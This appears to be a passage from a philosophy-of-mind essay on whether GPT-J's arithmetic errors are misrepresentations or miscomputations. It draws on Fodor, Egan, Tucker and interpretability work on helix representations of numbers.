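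This reply is weakest for sums that never occurred in training. The training text can contain almost none of the roughly 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so the history of training fits both addition and any function that differs from it only on the missing pairs. Kripke raises the same difficulty for people, whose dispositions also cover only finitely many sums.

Mechanistic evidence could help determine whether the model is computing something other than addition. If the same components handle familiar and unfamiliar sums in the same way, it is reasonable to judge both as attempts at addition. If some component treats long numbers differently, there is a stronger case that the model is computing something else, though it might only be using a worse method of adding.

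### Explaining successes as well as failures

Shea holds that correct representations should help explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentations why it fails. M does badly by this test because it only lists the model's answers. It doesn't explain why four fifths of them equal the sum, or why most of the wrong ones are off by exactly ten. The hypothesis that GPT-J adds using circles, but imprecisely, explains both.

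Facchin adds in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that such explanations cover patterns of success and failure. If a hand reaches past a cup because the brain calculated too long a movement, a larger miscalculation should make it overshoot further. In the simplified helix code, the answer is wrong by ten if the circle of period 100 is off by 5 to 15 numbers, and wrong by twenty if it is off by 15 to 25. These sizes make sense only as distances from 73. If 63 is simply the correct value of M, the answer has no error that could grow with the error in the circle.

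The reply works for systematic errors too, since a bias is a pattern. But it depends on the errors having a pattern, and nobody seems to have measured these distances on the sums that GPT-J gets wrong. Facchin thinks such a pattern is missing when image classifiers confidently mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to notice. If tiny shifts in the answer helix caused errors of every size, this explanation would be much less convincing.

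### Errors that depend on right answers

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem is called asymmetric dependence. Cows at night trigger the "horse" state only because horses do, so the state means "horse". If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped triggering it, horses still would.

For addition, one link runs from problems such as 40+23 to the state for 63, and the other runs from 45+28 to the same state. Researchers can edit a network, so they could test the dependence directly:

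1. Correct the answer to 45+28 and check that 40+23 still leads to the state for 63.
2. Stop 40+23 and the other sums of 63 from reaching that state, and check whether 45+28 stops reaching it as well.

Repairing four embeddings in Llama 3 1B is a partial precedent for the first step, since it removed some errors by moving misplaced states towards the pattern of the others. The second step is harder to interpret. With enough retraining, researchers could probably make a network answer 12 to every problem whose sum is 63 and still answer 63 to 45+28. The result would depend on which edits count as fair, which Fodor's idea doesn't settle for a neural network.

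The asymmetric dependence theory can probably accommodate the bias towards smaller answers. Removing the bias should correct some wrong answers and leave most of the right ones unchanged, so the errors depend on the bias in a way that most of the right answers don't. Like Millikan's theory, it has trouble if GPT-J answers 170 to every problem whose sum is 180, because the state for 180 would then have no correct uses on which the errors could depend.

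### Fixing the function first

The philosopher Frances Egan starts with the function a system computes, rather than using errors to find out what that function is. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, she holds that a system computes addition if some mapping pairs its physical states with numbers so that entering the states for n and m causes it to enter the state for n+m. The mapping to addition lets us say that a wet calculator or a drunk person has miscalculated, which a description of the physical changes alone would not.

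This works for a device that normally adds and occasionally malfunctions, but nothing interferes with GPT-J when it gets a sum wrong. Jared Warren's reply to Kripke, which the encyclopedia also discusses, has the same limitation. He suggests that Jones means addition if, when she is clear-headed, the share of her answers that are wrong approaches zero as she does more sums. GPT-J gets about one in five two-digit sums wrong even with nothing impairing it.

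By Egan's strict definition, then, GPT-J doesn't compute addition. But Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* offers a better option by distinguishing two kinds of content. Mathematical content consists of the inputs and outputs of the function a device computes. Cognitive content concerns the task the device helps with, such as seeing. A visual mechanism that smooths an image computes the same function in dim light as in daylight, but in dim light the result may lead the viewer to mistake a shadow for an edge. The mechanism then misrepresents the shadow, although it has done its usual mathematics correctly.

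GPT-J could be a similar case. It may correctly compute its own function, which is roughly to combine imprecise rotations and score the possible answers, and still misrepresent the sum. This seems the most plausible reply to the sceptic, because the model can compute M without that making 63 a correct answer. The reply also works if the model has a systematic bias, since the bias would be part of the function it computes.

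The disadvantage is that Egan lets the theorist's interests determine cognitive content. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Whether GPT-J is wrong would then depend partly on whether researchers want to explain addition. Training offers a less arbitrary way to choose the task, so Egan's distinction works better combined with the reply from training.

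Facchin objects that even the mathematical contents are indeterminate. We can also interpret a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9 as computing a function on US presidents, in which Jackson (7th) and Harrison (9th) yield Lincoln (16th). This is a problem for Egan, but it doesn't help someone who doubts that wrong sums are errors. If the device gives 15 for 7+9, then on the other interpretation it gives Buchanan instead of Lincoln, so renaming the inputs and outputs doesn't remove the mistake.

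### Misrepresentation and miscomputation

A wrong answer can come from a false representation or from a wrong step. Gualtiero Piccinini defines miscomputation as a failure to follow every step of the procedure a system is supposed to follow. The table shows how these two errors can combine on the circle of period 100 when a model answers 45+28 with 63.

| Fault | State for 45 | State for 28 | Answer helix |
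|---|---|---|---|
| False operand, correct steps | 126° (35) | 100.8° (28) | 226.8° (63) |
| True operands, wrong addition step | 162° (45) | 100.8° (28) | 226.8° (63) |
| True operands and true answer helix, wrong readout step | 162° (45) | 100.8° (28) | 262.8° (73) |

In the second case, a miscomputation produces a misrepresentation, because a wrong step turns two true states into a false one. A readout failure is also a miscomputation, but all the number states are true. Describing a wrong answer as "the model misrepresented the sum" would miss these differences.

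Philosophers disagree about whether mistakes like GPT-J's count as miscomputation in the strict sense. Fresco and Primiero distinguish errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of design. GPT-J's mistakes resemble errors of design, if we treat training as the designer, because the computer carries out the network's operations as specified. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that neither kind of error is miscomputation. If a circuit that computes AND changes physically so that it computes OR, it has malfunctioned, but it now computes OR correctly. On this view, GPT-J computes M without error and the fault lies in its training, so the sceptic is right about the computation but can't conclude that nothing went wrong.

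*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker 2018) keeps the term "miscomputation" by separating what a system computes, which depends on how it actually behaves and would behave on other inputs, from what it should compute, which depends on a norm. On this account, GPT-J miscomputes because it computes M but should add. The account fits GPT-J well because it allows for miscomputation in which no part is broken. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker criticises Piccinini, as well as Fresco and Primiero, for conflating miscomputation with malfunction.

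*The Challenge of Miscomputation* (Fresco and Shagrir, 2026) poses a dilemma for accounts that define computation by a norm. If the norm is to add, a system that fails to add isn't computing at all. If the norm is only to compute some function, the system can't fail. Tucker's account seems to avoid this dilemma by separating what a system computes from the norm it should meet. GPT-J then counts as computing M whatever the norm is, so it can compute and still be wrong.

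### Does interpretability research have a standard of error?

Wentworth and Petersen argue that most interpretability work ignores misrepresentation. Researchers typically look for an activation that occurs if and only if some property is present. If the network is sometimes wrong about the property, its real representation will fail this test and seem to have several meanings. Suppose a neuron responds to every problem with a sum of 63, and also to 10 of the 74 problems with a sum of 73. A researcher going by correlations would label it "63, or sometimes 73", but it might stand for 63 and misfire on those ten problems.

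The criticism is only partly fair to the work on addition, because researchers there also use activation patching. But patching measures a state's effect on the output, which doesn't settle what the state should do. If inserting the state for 63 makes the model answer 63, that also fits the disjunctive reading. Researchers usually set the standard earlier, when they decide which answers are correct. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only the sums that GPT-J gets right, which assumes that the model is supposed to add.

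A reader of the dialogue suggested testing a state by the predictions it leads to. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark will expect to see a horse when the light comes on. Researchers could ask the model whether 45+28 is more than 70. If it answers no, it is treating the sum as 63 in other tasks too. A sceptic can reinterpret the comparison as well, but each further use of the sum makes it more contrived to claim that the model is correctly computing something other than addition. This test doesn't depend on the model's training history, so it could also be used on sums that weren't in the training data.

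Wentworth suggests, as one workable approach and not necessarily the right one, looking at what training optimised an activation to do. Pythia-6.9B, one of the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix, suits this because its developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Researchers could take sums that the final model gets wrong and track the answer's position on the helix across checkpoints. If it moved steadily towards the position for the right sum and stopped short, this would be good evidence that the state is an incompletely learned representation of that sum. If it settled early at the wrong position while the readout kept changing, the later layers may have adapted to that position, and it might no longer be accurate to call it wrong.
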